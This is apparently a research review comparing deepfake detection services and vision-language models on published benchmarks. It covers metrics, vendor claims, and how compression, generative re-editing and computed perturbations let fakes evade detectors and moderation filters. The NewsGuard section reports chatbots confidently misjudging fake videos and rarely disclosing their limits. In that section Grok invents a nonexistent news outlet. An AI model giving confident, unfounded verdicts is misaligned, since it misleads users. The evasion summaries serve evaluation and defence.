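Deepfake Detector goes from far behind to well ahead, although the detector itself has not changed. The figures in the bottom row are imprecise because they rely on false alarm rates from only 32 genuine images, but modest changes to them would not undo the reversal.

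The studies also define "fake" differently. Chandra and colleagues left out cartoons and ordinary Photoshop edits, and counted a real photo with a caption or sticker on it as real. Lin and colleagues told their annotators to treat memes, cartoons and Photoshopped pictures as fake. A detector that correctly found no sign of AI generation in a real photo of a senator with a joke caption could therefore be scored right in the first study and wrong in the second. Some of the misses in *Fit for Purpose?* may have this cause. A service meant only to detect AI-generated pictures hasn't failed when it passes a Photoshopped one, but a user who takes "not AI" to mean "true" will still be deceived.

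Even on the same images, results from detectors of different dates need careful comparison. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's April 2026 detector on the images of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and got an AUC of 0.915, against 0.90 for the best commercial service in the original study. They call this parity because the difference is within the margin of error. But BitMind had 16 more months to train its detector on fakes from 2024 and later. Miyachi and Uys describe checking several other test sets for overlap with their training data, but they don't list this one. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of genuine images, their detector caught 58% of the fakes, while the older service caught 71% with a false alarm rate that also works out at about 1%.

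### How vendors respond to low scores

Lin and colleagues report that several detection companies advertise accuracy above 98% or 99%. They found that four of the nine image tools they tested were less than 65% accurate, but they don't name the companies that made the claims, so those four tools may come from other companies. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews earlier tests and describes the accuracy that Chandra and colleagues measured as markedly lower than what vendors advertise.

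An advertised accuracy of 98% isn't necessarily false. As the 5% row above shows, a tool that misses most fakes can still reach 97% if nearly all the files it checks are genuine. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) explains that no one can reproduce or compare vendors' internal results, because vendors test on private collections and don't release the generators, the number of files or the mix of real and fake. The paper promotes a vendor's first place on an independent audio leaderboard, so the vendor has an interest in making internal tests look bad, but the criticism is correct. The paper also acknowledges that first place on that leaderboard changed hands three times in five releases.

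Independent researchers have tested the products but haven't confirmed the advertised figures. Deepfake-Eval-2024 doesn't identify which company got which score, because contracts with the vendors required the researchers to hide it. A buyer therefore can't find out which of the seven suppliers had the best image detector in December 2024, and none of the seven has had to explain a low score in public. Lin and colleagues, who secured their own access to the tools, did name them. Neither paper includes a reply from a vendor.

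BitMind's paper is the fullest response from a vendor to a poor result. Miyachi and Uys cite an independent audit which found that public detection tools, including BitMind's, caught few fakes in practice. They do not dispute the finding, and they report that at a 1% false alarm rate their detector catches 58% of fake images and only 24% of fake videos on Deepfake-Eval-2024, although its AUC for video, 0.822, seems respectable.

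Their remedy is constant retraining. BitMind draws on an open competition that rewards some participants for making fakes that get past the current detectors and others for building detectors that catch them. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of the image detector on output from recent generators. The AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on other images from those generators, so the test shows that retraining improves detection for generators included in the training data, but not whether it helps with new ones.

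They also tried the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months after its release. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. That is much better than the six-month drop that Richings and colleagues measured, but the fakes came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data. The set also contained no genuine files, so the test could not measure false alarms.

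All of these are a company's tests of its own product. Miyachi and Uys have published their testing code, and they promise that at publication BitMind's paying customers will get the exact version tested, so that outsiders can repeat the tests. They acknowledge that once BitMind releases its next version, anyone who reruns the tests will be measuring a different detector.

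## Detection services compared with general vision-language models

Anyone who already pays for a general vision-language model can ask it whether a picture is fake, without subscribing to a detection service. Two studies have tested both kinds of system on the same pictures. In *VendorBench-100*, from July 2026, the best general model finished far behind the two best detection services. But on the political images that Lin and colleagues used in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked fakes above genuine pictures as well as any detection service did.

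### One hundred hard images

The VendorBench researchers, from a university in Portugal and two institutions in India, picked 79 fake images and 21 genuine ones by hand. Some of the fakes are face swaps on ordinary selfies, where everything except the face is authentic. Others are frames from videos generated by OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, or talking avatars from the company HeyGen. The researchers rate real photos altered with a Samsung phone's AI editing tool as the hardest group. Most of such a picture is authentic, so a score for the whole picture leans towards "real". In 78 of the 100 images, the longer side is 256 pixels or less, which removes much of the fine detail that many detectors look for.

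Five detection services, seven vision-language models and 24 free detectors classified the images. The researchers gave the images neutral names such as 001.jpg, because a file name might influence a vision-language model's answer. They converted every answer into a probability from 0 to 1 that the image was fake, and applied a threshold of 0.5. They gave all the vision-language models the same prompt, which asked for a verdict and a probability, and didn't tune it for any of them.

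### Why the researchers didn't rank by accuracy

A system that always answers "fake" would be right on 79 of these 100 images, so accuracy makes a useless system look decent. F1, another common score, combines precision, the share of "fake" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of fakes that the system catches.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system that always answers "fake" has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.58 ÷ 1.79 = 0.88. F1 overstates this system's performance even more than accuracy does, because it does not count genuine images that a system correctly identifies.

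The researchers instead ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes caught, FN the number of fakes missed, TN the number of genuine images passed and FP the number of genuine images flagged as fake. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes and missed 13. It passed 19 genuine images and wrongly flagged the other two. Its coefficient is therefore (66 × 19 − 2 × 13) ÷ √(68 × 79 × 21 × 32), or 0.65.

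A system that always answers "fake" never labels a genuine image as genuine and never misses a fake, so both products in the numerator are 0. The denominator is also 0, and by convention statisticians set the result to 0.

### Two services well ahead of the rest

The table lists all the services and general models, plus the two most notable free detectors. The counts follow from the published rates.

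| System | Kind | Fakes caught (of 79) | Genuine images flagged (of 21) | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Service | 77 (of 78) | 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | Service | 66 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | General model | 41 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| TruthScan | Service | 28 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 28 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Hive | Service | 24 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
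| NTIRE 2026 entry | Free detector | 43 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | General model | 27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Sightengine | Service | 20 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| DRCT | Free detector | 28 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General model | 13 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron | General model | 17 (of 73) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| GPT | General model | 18 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | General model | 71 | 21 | −0.15 | 0.47 |

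The median coefficient was 0.32 for the services, 0.20 for the general models and 0.06 for the free detectors. There were only five services, so their median is TruthScan's score. The groups overlap a good deal. Gemini outperformed three of the five services, and DRCT, a free academic detector, had a higher AUC than any general model.

Neural Defend led on both measures but also flagged more genuine pictures as fake than any other service. This may be partly because it runs several checks on each picture and the researchers used the highest score, so one high score was enough for a "fake" verdict.

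Six of the seven general models rarely flagged a genuine picture, but they missed between 48% and 84% of the fakes. The seventh, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, flagged all 21 genuine pictures and still missed eight fakes. Always answering "fake" would have been better, yet GLM-5.2's accuracy was 71%, higher than Gemini's 61%.

A free detector from a master's thesis had the lowest coefficient, −0.43. Its AUC was 0.17, so reversing its answers would have raised it to 0.83, higher than any general model's. The researchers had decided in advance not to reverse any system's labels, because doing so after seeing the results would inflate the scores.

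With so few genuine images, the coefficient can also depend heavily on one or two answers. One free detector called 98 of the 100 images fake and still finished eighth of 36, with a coefficient of 0.28, because the two images it passed were genuine. If it had called those fake too, its coefficient would have been 0, the same as for a system that always answers "fake".

### Good rankings and poor decisions

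TruthScan had the second-highest AUC of all 36 systems, 0.92, but caught only 28 of the 79 fakes. The AUC means that when each fake was paired with each of the 21 genuine photos, the fake scored higher in about 92% of pairs. TruthScan flagged no genuine photos, so they all scored below 0.5, as did the 51 fakes it missed. Even those missed fakes outscored the genuine photo in about 88% of their pairs. The 0.5 threshold was too high for these pictures, and a lower one would have caught many more fakes but also raised some false alarms.

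Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same number of right and wrong verdicts as TruthScan, but its AUC was 0.79. By the same calculation, a fake it missed scored higher than a genuine photo in only 68% of pairs, so lowering the threshold would help it less.

The VendorBench paper calls TruthScan, Hive, DRCT and Claude Opus 4.8 miscalibrated, and concludes that a high AUC can make a system look more useful than it is. That is true for a customer whose pictures are mostly fake, but a cautious threshold may suit a website that checks every upload. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were fake, then at the rates in this test TruthScan would catch 35 fakes and flag no genuine pictures, while Neural Defend would catch 99 and flag about 1,400 genuine pictures.

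The Matthews coefficient also depends on the share of images that are fake. If 5% of the images were fake and the error rates stayed the same, Neural Defend's coefficient would fall to 0.47 and TruthScan's would rise to 0.59. The ranking would reverse only if TruthScan raised almost no false alarms. If it flagged 1% of genuine images, which a sample of 21 can't rule out, the two coefficients would be about equal.

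Hive's AUC was 0.94 on the political images and 0.90 on VendorBench, but its miss rate at a fixed threshold rose from 18.5% to 70%. The small, partly authentic pictures in VendorBench probably lowered the scores of most fakes without changing their order much. A customer who set the threshold on one kind of picture could therefore get very different results on another.

### What the 100 images cannot settle

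Each system judged each image once, and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals. The test had only 21 genuine images, so each false alarm raises the false alarm rate by almost five percentage points, and the differences between zero, one and two false alarms mean little. The large lead of Neural Defend and Reality Defender in fakes caught is a much more reliable result.

The researchers deliberately chose hard images, so the miss rates don't show how often these systems fail on everyday pictures. Many of the files were also small, which may have put the free detectors at a disadvantage, since many of them depend on fine pixel patterns.

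The results for the general models are the hardest to repeat because the researchers don't state which versions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen they used, and they collected some results through the companies' APIs and others by automating a web browser. They cite the GPT-4 technical report for GPT, so its weak result may come from an old model.

VendorBench did not test any general recognition service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It did test Google's Gemini model, but that result is not evidence about Google Cloud Vision, a separate product. The result is more relevant to customers of Google's dedicated video service, whom Google is directing to Gemini, although VendorBench used only still images.

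### General models on political images

Lin and colleagues gave ten vision-language models the same political images as the commercial tools. The four paid models were the best at ranking them, apart from Gemini:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged (worked out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 0.65 | 6.5% | 13 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 0.93 | 14.0% | 1 of 32 |
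| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 0.97 | 18.0% | Apparently none |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 81.5% | 0.90 | 20.1% | 3 of 32 |

Always answering "fake" would score 86%, and only Gemini and Claude did slightly better. Gemini has the highest accuracy because it readily labeled images fake, and most of them were. Claude ranks first on the Matthews coefficient with about 0.66, followed by GPT-5 with 0.62 and Gemini with 0.53. Reality Defender, the most accurate commercial tool on these images, would get about 0.76.

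GPT-5 had the highest AUC of any system in the study, including the commercial tools, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed almost one fake in five. Like TruthScan in VendorBench, it ranked the pictures well but labeled too few of them as fake.

The model versions differ between the two studies, but the pictures probably explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues counted memes and cartoons as fakes, and a general model can easily recognise a cartoon. A face swap on a 256-pixel selfie offers no such clue. Fact-checkers had also covered some of the political images. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models benefit from searching online, though they don't show that any model did so during the test. A model could also have learned about a well-known fake from its training data. In either case, part of the good score would come from knowledge of the event, which wouldn't help with a new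 picture that nobody has written about.

### General models on new portraits

Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested six models on portraits that no fact-checker could have covered. They generated 350 faces with seven leading image generators of December 2025 and added 50 genuine photos from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a research collection. They showed each model one picture at a time. Random guessing would score about 50%.

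| Model | Accuracy on single pictures | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% |

Newer GPT and Gemini models did better than older ones, but accuracy depended at least as much on which generator made the fakes. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on single pictures was 81% when the fakes came from Flux.2 Pro and 50%, no better than guessing, when they came from Gemini 3. Models were not significantly better at judging pictures from their own company's generators, so a customer can't assume that ChatGPT will recognise pictures made with ChatGPT.

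*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives a more favourable picture by comparing 19 models with 1,667 people. Both groups judged the same kind of portraits, a mix of photos from Flickr-Faces-HQ and matching fakes from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. According to the title, the best models are ahead at detection but not at calibration, which is how well someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. This makes a model's confidence less useful for deciding which pictures need a human check.

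The researchers first gave the models four labelled examples, which most users wouldn't do, although the people also had four practice rounds. The fakes dated from July 2025 and the researchers ran the models in June and July 2026, so the results show how well current models recognise year-old fakes. Salamon and colleagues' results suggest that fakes from newer generators would be harder to recognise.

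### Chatbots shown AI-generated videos

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test of three chatbots on video by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard's analysts used Sora to make 20 videos that illustrated false news stories. Sora puts a visible moving logo on its videos, and the analysts used a free online tool to remove it from one copy of each. They uploaded both copies to each chatbot and asked two questions about each copy, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Each chatbot therefore gave 40 answers on videos with the logo and 40 on videos without it.

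| Chatbot | Failure rate without the logo | Failure rate with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots did well in the last column mainly because they could read the logo. Grok didn't always interpret it correctly. In one case, it attributed a fake report about Chinese fighter jets to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

NewsGuard's test included no genuine videos, so it measured misses but not false alarms. A chatbot that answered "AI-generated" every time would have had a failure rate of 0%. The failure rates also include cases where the chatbot declined to judge.

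An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content from its own AI tools. By the companies' accounts, neither ChatGPT nor Gemini was meant to detect Sora videos. But the chatbots rarely told users about this limitation. ChatGPT disclosed it in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

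General vision-language models answer questions about authenticity, whereas a celebrity recognition service only returns a name. ChatGPT said that one fake "does not appear to be AI-generated". When shown a fake of US immigration officers arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported the story. A user who gets a confident wrong answer to a direct question has good reason to call it a failure, whatever the product's purpose.

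Later models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested general models on generated videos of crises. GPT-5.5 called almost every video real, recognising over 99% of the real videos but only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos recognised.

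Trained detectors have done better than general models on the same videos, at least when the general models were small. In *RobustSora* (2025), the best trained video detector was 82% accurate, while models from the Qwen family scored between 52% and 59%. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) used AI versions of ASMR videos, which feature soft sounds and close-up actions that viewers find relaxing. Even leading vision-language models were unreliable at detecting the fakes, although human viewers weren't deceived.

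The political videos are a partial exception. Lin and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-5 on them, higher than the 0.78 of the best commercial tool. But GPT-5 missed 37% of the fake videos at the 0.5 threshold, and all four paid models were less accurate than always answering "fake" would have been. To limit costs, the researchers sent the models only ten still frames from each video, so the test can't show whether a model would do better or worse with the whole clip. If any frame scored above 0.5, they combined the scores by averaging only the frames that did, which makes a "fake" verdict more likely.

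### How the prompt affects the score

A detection service returns its score in a fixed format, but the tester decides what to ask a general model, and that choice determines which measures can be calculated. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025) reports that in 2024 researchers asked GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 whether an image was AI-generated and how probable this was. Only the second question yields the scores needed to calculate an AUC.

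Lin and colleagues told the models to reply only with a number from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a picture was "AI-generated". Their labels also counted Photoshopped pictures as fake, so a model that correctly rated a Photoshopped picture as unlikely to be AI-generated could be scored as having missed a fake.

Salamon and colleagues also showed the models a genuine photo beside a fake and asked which one was AI-generated. This test needs no threshold, so the share of correct answers means nearly the same thing as an AUC. The researchers expected the comparison to help, and the three GPT models did improve slightly, though GPT-5.2's gain could have been chance. Gemini 2.5's score fell from 62.6% to 45.5%, a statistically significant drop. When the fake came from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 identified it only 21% of the time and usually picked the real photo instead.

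Changing only the prompt's wording may matter less. The study of crisis videos used three prompts, which asked for a yes-or-no verdict, a diagnosis or a rating. The share of fakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught varied by less than three percentage points across the prompts, and GPT-5.5 missed nearly all the fakes with all three. On this evidence, a customer can't fix a weak video detector by rewriting the prompt. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested still images, describes performance as highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, but it used only one prompt, so it didn't test this.

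Their test, by researchers at Australia's national science agency including the Shahroz Tariq of the celebrity study, did find that the same model sometimes changed its verdict when asked about the same picture again. This is a problem for studies like VendorBench that ask once. It also found large differences between chatbots on a set of 70 fakes and 30 genuine images:

| Chatbot | Fakes recognised | Genuine images recognised |
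|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 53 of 70 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 70 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 70 | 27 of 30 |
| Grok 3 | 8 of 70 | 17 of 30 |

Gemini scored high on genuine images mostly because it tended to label images "real". ChatGPT had a narrower weakness, mistaking generated vintage-style pictures for real photographs. When the team collected more vintage-style fakes to check, ChatGPT labelled all of them real. An attacker could exploit this by adding film grain and sepia tones to a fake.

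### How refusals affect the score

The Australian prompt also allowed "Inconclusive" as an answer. The researchers don't explain how they counted such answers, but presumably they counted them as wrong. *VendorBench-100* leaves missing answers out of the scores and reports coverage, the share of images on which a system gave a verdict. NewsGuard counts missing answers as failures.

Suppose a chatbot is shown 40 fakes, recognises ten, calls ten real and declines to judge the other 20. NewsGuard's method counts the refusals as failures, so the failure rate is 75%. VendorBench's method leaves them out of the miss rate, so the chatbot misses 50% of the fakes it judges and has a coverage of 50%. Both results are accurate, but a reader who saw only the two failure rates could think they came from different chatbots.

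Missing verdicts had little effect on the VendorBench results. Nemotron gave no verdict on six fakes, and counting those as misses would lower its share of fakes caught from 23% to 22%. Refusals may matter more for pictures that trigger a company's content rules. Lin and colleagues report that the paid models sometimes stopped because the companies' restrictions flagged an image as inappropriate, and sometimes did not follow the required format. The published rates for Qwen-VL-Max fit a set of 221 images rather than the full 232, so it apparently gave no usable answer on 11 images, all of them fakes. Counting those as misses would raise its miss rate from 20% to about 25%.

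Models can also refuse to assess genuine pictures. In the study by Salamon and colleagues, Gemini 3's safety filter blocked an ordinary portrait photo. Software that treated no answer as "fake" would have rejected a real person's picture, while software that treated it as "real" would let an attacker through with any fake that triggers the filter. For a person reading the reply, "I can't tell" is better than a confident mistake, so NewsGuard's method is harsh on chatbots that admit uncertainty.

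The companies also dispute how testers reach their models. After the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that chatbots had made errors about AI-generated images, Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. OpenAI objected that a test through the programming interface doesn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the files. These are fair points about what the public would see, but a company that builds a moderation tool on the programming interface will get the interface's answers, so the interface is the right one to test for that customer.

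## How edits to an image change the verdict

By the time a picture reaches a company, a messaging app may have shrunk it, a website may have compressed it, and someone may have cropped or retouched it. Someone may also have altered it on purpose to make software misjudge it. Any of these edits can change a service's score, even when people still see the same picture.

### Three kinds of change

| Change | Why the score can move | Who makes it |
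|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling, such as compression, resizing and cropping | It removes fine detail that the model relies on | Anyone, usually without thinking about it |
| Re-editing with a generative tool | The tool redraws the picture, which removes traces of the first fake and leaves traces of the tool | People improving a photo, and people hiding a fake |
| Computed perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes | Software picks the pattern because it pushes a model towards the wrong answer | Only a deliberate opponent |

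None of these changes requires access to the service's internals. Handling and re-editing alter the picture itself, so any model receives different pixels. An opponent does need a model whose calculations they can follow to compute a perturbation, and commercial services keep theirs hidden. But detectors trained for the same task often rely on similar patterns, so a perturbation computed on a public detector may also mislead a hidden one. Researchers call this transfer.

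The effect also depends on how close the picture's original score was to the threshold. If a service flags everything above 0.5, a slight edit can get a fake that scored 0.52 past the detector, while one that scored 0.99 needs a much larger change.

### Noise, blur and colour on general cloud services

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added random specks, or noise, to 100 photographs until Google's service returned labels unrelated to the originals. In one example, the top label for a teapot became "Biology", although a person could still see the teapot. The service also stopped finding faces and reading text in noisy pictures. The test shows how much noise the service could tolerate, not how often it failed on ordinary photos. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service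 as more robust than in earlier years but found that rotating a picture could still change its labels.

These results are history, since Google has had years to retrain its models. The current evidence is the July 2026 study by Alecci and colleagues, who made about 600,000 requests to the content filters of Amazon, Google and OpenAI. To compare the three, they used 1,000 pornographic pictures from a research collection. They applied seven simple changes, including blur, noise and the removal of colour, and measured how often a flagged picture then passed:

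bypass rate = flagged pictures that pass after the change ÷ all pictures flagged before it

Three of the changes alter the colours in a fixed way. The other four vary in strength, so the researchers used a measure of image similarity to exclude versions that differed too much from the original. The last column below gives the rates for one of these four at a moderate similarity limit.

| Service | Clean pictures flagged | Bypass rate, fixed colour changes | Bypass rate, one adjustable change |
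|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 of 1,000 | 2–44% | 46% |
| Google SafeSearch | 985 of 1,000 | 1–6% | 32% |
| OpenAI moderation | 912 of 1,000 | 1–8% | 30% |

A customer who acts only on some of Amazon's moderation labels, or only on high confidence scores, would probably let more of the altered pictures through than the researchers' rule did.

OpenAI's filter did worse on other kinds of content. The fixed colour changes got 16% to 35% of the flagged pictures past it in a mixed collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, and 14% to 21% in a collection of hateful memes. Pictures of self-harm passed more often than sexual or violent ones. One likely reason for the worse results is that many of the flagged pictures were only just over the threshold, since OpenAI had flagged 91% of the pornographic pictures but only 23% of the mixed collection and 12% of the memes. The study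 doesn't test this explanation.

The researchers also strengthened each adjustable change without limiting the damage to the picture. Between 86% and 100% of the pornographic pictures that OpenAI had flagged then passed at some strength. These figures are weaker evidence about the filter, because a picture that has lost most of its content may no longer deserve a flag.

A content filter that passes a blurred pornographic picture has misclassified what the picture shows, but it hasn't classified the picture as authentic. The study therefore shows that edits can easily change the answers of general cloud services, not that these services accept fakes as genuine. The researchers had in mind a user who alters a picture to get it past the filter. But poor cameras also add noise and blur, and people often post black-and-white photos, so some unsafe pictures will get through when nobody is trying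 to evade the filter.

### Face swaps after shrinking, compression and enhancement

The largest test of how minor quality changes affect detectors used free research models. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 face swaps with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six open detectors on them. They also made versions that were shrunk, compressed, or run through software that sharpens and repairs faces. The table gives the AUC for the SimSwap fakes. The Inswapper results followed much the same pattern.

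| Detector | Original fakes | Shrunk | Compressed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.955 | 0.386 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| MAT | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.881 | 0.763 |
| CADDM | 0.782 | 0.627 | 0.679 | 0.598 |
| RECCE | 0.567 | 0.382 | 0.522 | 0.694 |
| M2TR | 0.553 | 0.631 | 0.553 | 0.533 |
| FF | 0.517 | 0.629 | 0.549 | 0.202 |

SBI was the best detector on the original fakes but did worse than guessing once they were shrunk. It looks for traces of blending, which shrinking can remove. Some other detectors improved. Pirogov and Artemev suggest that compression acted as a signal for MAT and FF, which then scored all the compressed pictures as fake.

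The test is limited because the researchers altered only the fakes and compared them with genuine photos in their original quality. An AUC of 0.386 means that the shrunken fakes usually scored as less suspicious than the full-size genuine photos. If a website shrinks every upload, the genuine photos lose detail too, and their scores may also fall. The AUC could then be much better or worse than in the table.

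Every deployed service receives images changed in these ways by accident, but the test better represents a fraudster who degrades a fake before submitting it. Sumsub, the researchers' employer, sells identity verification and is familiar with this problem. Fakes can also be degraded innocently, for example when a newsroom compares a much-shared fake with photos straight from its own photographers' cameras.

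The detectors also flagged many genuine photos. At a threshold of 0.5, SBI caught 99% of the original SimSwap fakes but flagged about 60% of the genuine photos, while MAT caught practically all the fakes but flagged about 93% of the genuine ones. These rates follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that the study reports. A customer who used either detector at that threshold would get many false alarms even before the images were compressed. Sumsub has a commercial interest in showing that free detectors are weak, but the researchers published their code and data, so others can check the results.

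### Deepfakes re-edited with a commercial generator

Re-editing an image replaces detail with new detail. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 100 manipulated faces from a standard research collection and used image generators to make them look more natural. They then sent both versions to two Hive services, one for deepfakes and one for AI-generated images, and to several open detectors.

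Kim and colleagues used 1,000 genuine portrait photos to set two thresholds for each detector, a strict one that flagged 1% of the photos and a looser one that flagged 10%. The ranges below cover several versions of the edit and the three commercial generators they tried (Flux, ChatGPT and Gemini).

| Hive service | Pictures | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
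| Deepfake detector | Before re-editing | 85% | 94% |
| Deepfake detector | After re-editing | 0–10% | 6–65% |
| AI-image detector | Before re-editing | 0% | 18% |
| AI-image detector | After re-editing | 2–51% | 63–94% |

The edit nearly reversed the two services' results. Before it, each picture was a real video frame with an altered face, which is what the deepfake detector is meant to detect. The AI-image detector's 0% on these pictures is not a serious failure, because a generator hadn't made the whole picture. Re-editing redrew the frame and replaced most of the old traces with the new generator's. The re-edited pictures still show a false face, so the deepfake detector did fail at its task.

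Open detectors of manipulated faces did no better. At the strict threshold, three versions of a detector called GenD caught 75% to 85% of the originals, but 0% to 12% after the images were re-edited with the commercial generators.

Re-editing also weakened Hive's AI-image detector on ordinary AI-generated pictures of objects and scenes. Its catch rate fell from 83% to between 14% and 41% at the strict threshold, but only from 94% to between 83% and 90% at the looser one. The detector evidently still picked up something unusual in most of these pictures, but not enough to score them above nearly all the genuine photos.

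This takes no technical skill, and someone who retouches a face swap just to make it prettier could evade a detector without meaning to. Kim and colleagues worded their requests as ordinary photo improvement and report that the generators refused fewer than 5% of them. Amazon's face comparison service still consistently matched the pictures from Flux and Gemini to the originals. ChatGPT changed the faces more, and its pictures matched less often.

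These results come from 100 pictures. The fakes were video frames, and the genuine photos were high-quality portraits. The strict threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the ten highest-scoring photos out of 1,000. On ordinary phone pictures, its false alarm rate might be well above 1%, or below it.

The main experiments also re-edited only fakes. Many people now retouch genuine photos with the same tools, and Hive's AI-image detector would presumably flag some of those. Whether those flags count as false alarms depends on whether the customer wants to detect any use of AI or only misleading pictures.

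A watermark check might now catch some of what Hive missed. Kim and colleagues list the generators available in February 2026, before OpenAI adopted SynthID. A deepfake re-edited with ChatGPT or Gemini today may carry a SynthID watermark, and Google's "made or edited" label would be accurate for it. The study didn't test this, and Kim and colleagues warn that invisible watermarks may not survive reuse.

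### Perturbations computed on other detectors

Computed perturbations are always deliberate. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a set of 216,000 altered images to test how well detectors handle them. They computed the perturbations on seven open detectors at once, to exploit weaknesses that the seven share. They also tested the images on two commercial services that they had not used in the computation. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

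| Service | Clean fakes caught | Altered fakes caught | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Hive | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Eddoubi and colleagues call this test preliminary because it is so small, but the result for Sightengine is clear. Its average score for the fakes fell from 0.65 to 0.01, far below the threshold. Hive lost a net eight pictures, though another set of 50 could easily have shown a larger or smaller loss. Hive's partial resistance doesn't show that it is safe from this kind of attack. The researchers treat failure on RAID as strong evidence that a detector is weak, but they don't treat success as proof that it is strong, because an opponent could compute a perturbation for one particular service.

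Both services also missed many of the fakes that had not been altered to evade detection. The pictures came from older generators such as Stable Diffusion, and the researchers had cropped them to a small square and matched their compression to that of genuine photos. This ordinary handling may have caused the services to miss a third or more of these fakes, although the study doesn't separate its effect from other causes.

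Random noise held to the same limits as the computed perturbation lowered the open detectors' AUC by 10% to 16% of its original value, while the perturbation lowered it by 65% to 87%. The perturbation therefore does more than degrade the picture, and noise from a cheap camera is a poor guide to what a deliberate opponent can do. Nine other open detectors, which the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbations, lost 13% to 81% of their AUC at medium strength. The researchers don't claim that the changes are invisible, and they measured clear differences from the original pictures at the stronger settings.

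Eddoubi and colleagues also altered genuine pictures to make them look fake. When they tested each of the seven detectors on perturbations computed on the other six, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36 at the medium strength, so genuine pictures usually scored as more suspicious than fakes. An opponent could therefore use this method to discredit a real photograph, as with the forged watermarks that fooled Amazon's check. The genuine pictures in the commercial test were all unaltered, so its zero false alarms don't show whether Hive and Sightengine could resist this attack. Even for unaltered pictures, zero false alarms in 50 is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 6%.

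### Defences and their cost in false alarms

One defence is for customers to process a picture before sending it. Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy pictures, and Google's service then returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. They used different filters for specks and for another type of noise, so a customer would first have to work out which type a picture had. They also wanted to preserve accuracy on clean pictures, but they report no results for filtering those. In the 2019 study of rotated pictures, processing the pictures first also restored most of the labels.

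This defence suits labelling objects better than detecting fakes. A teapot is still recognisable after smoothing, but smoothing can remove the traces that expose a fake, as compression did for BitMind's detector.

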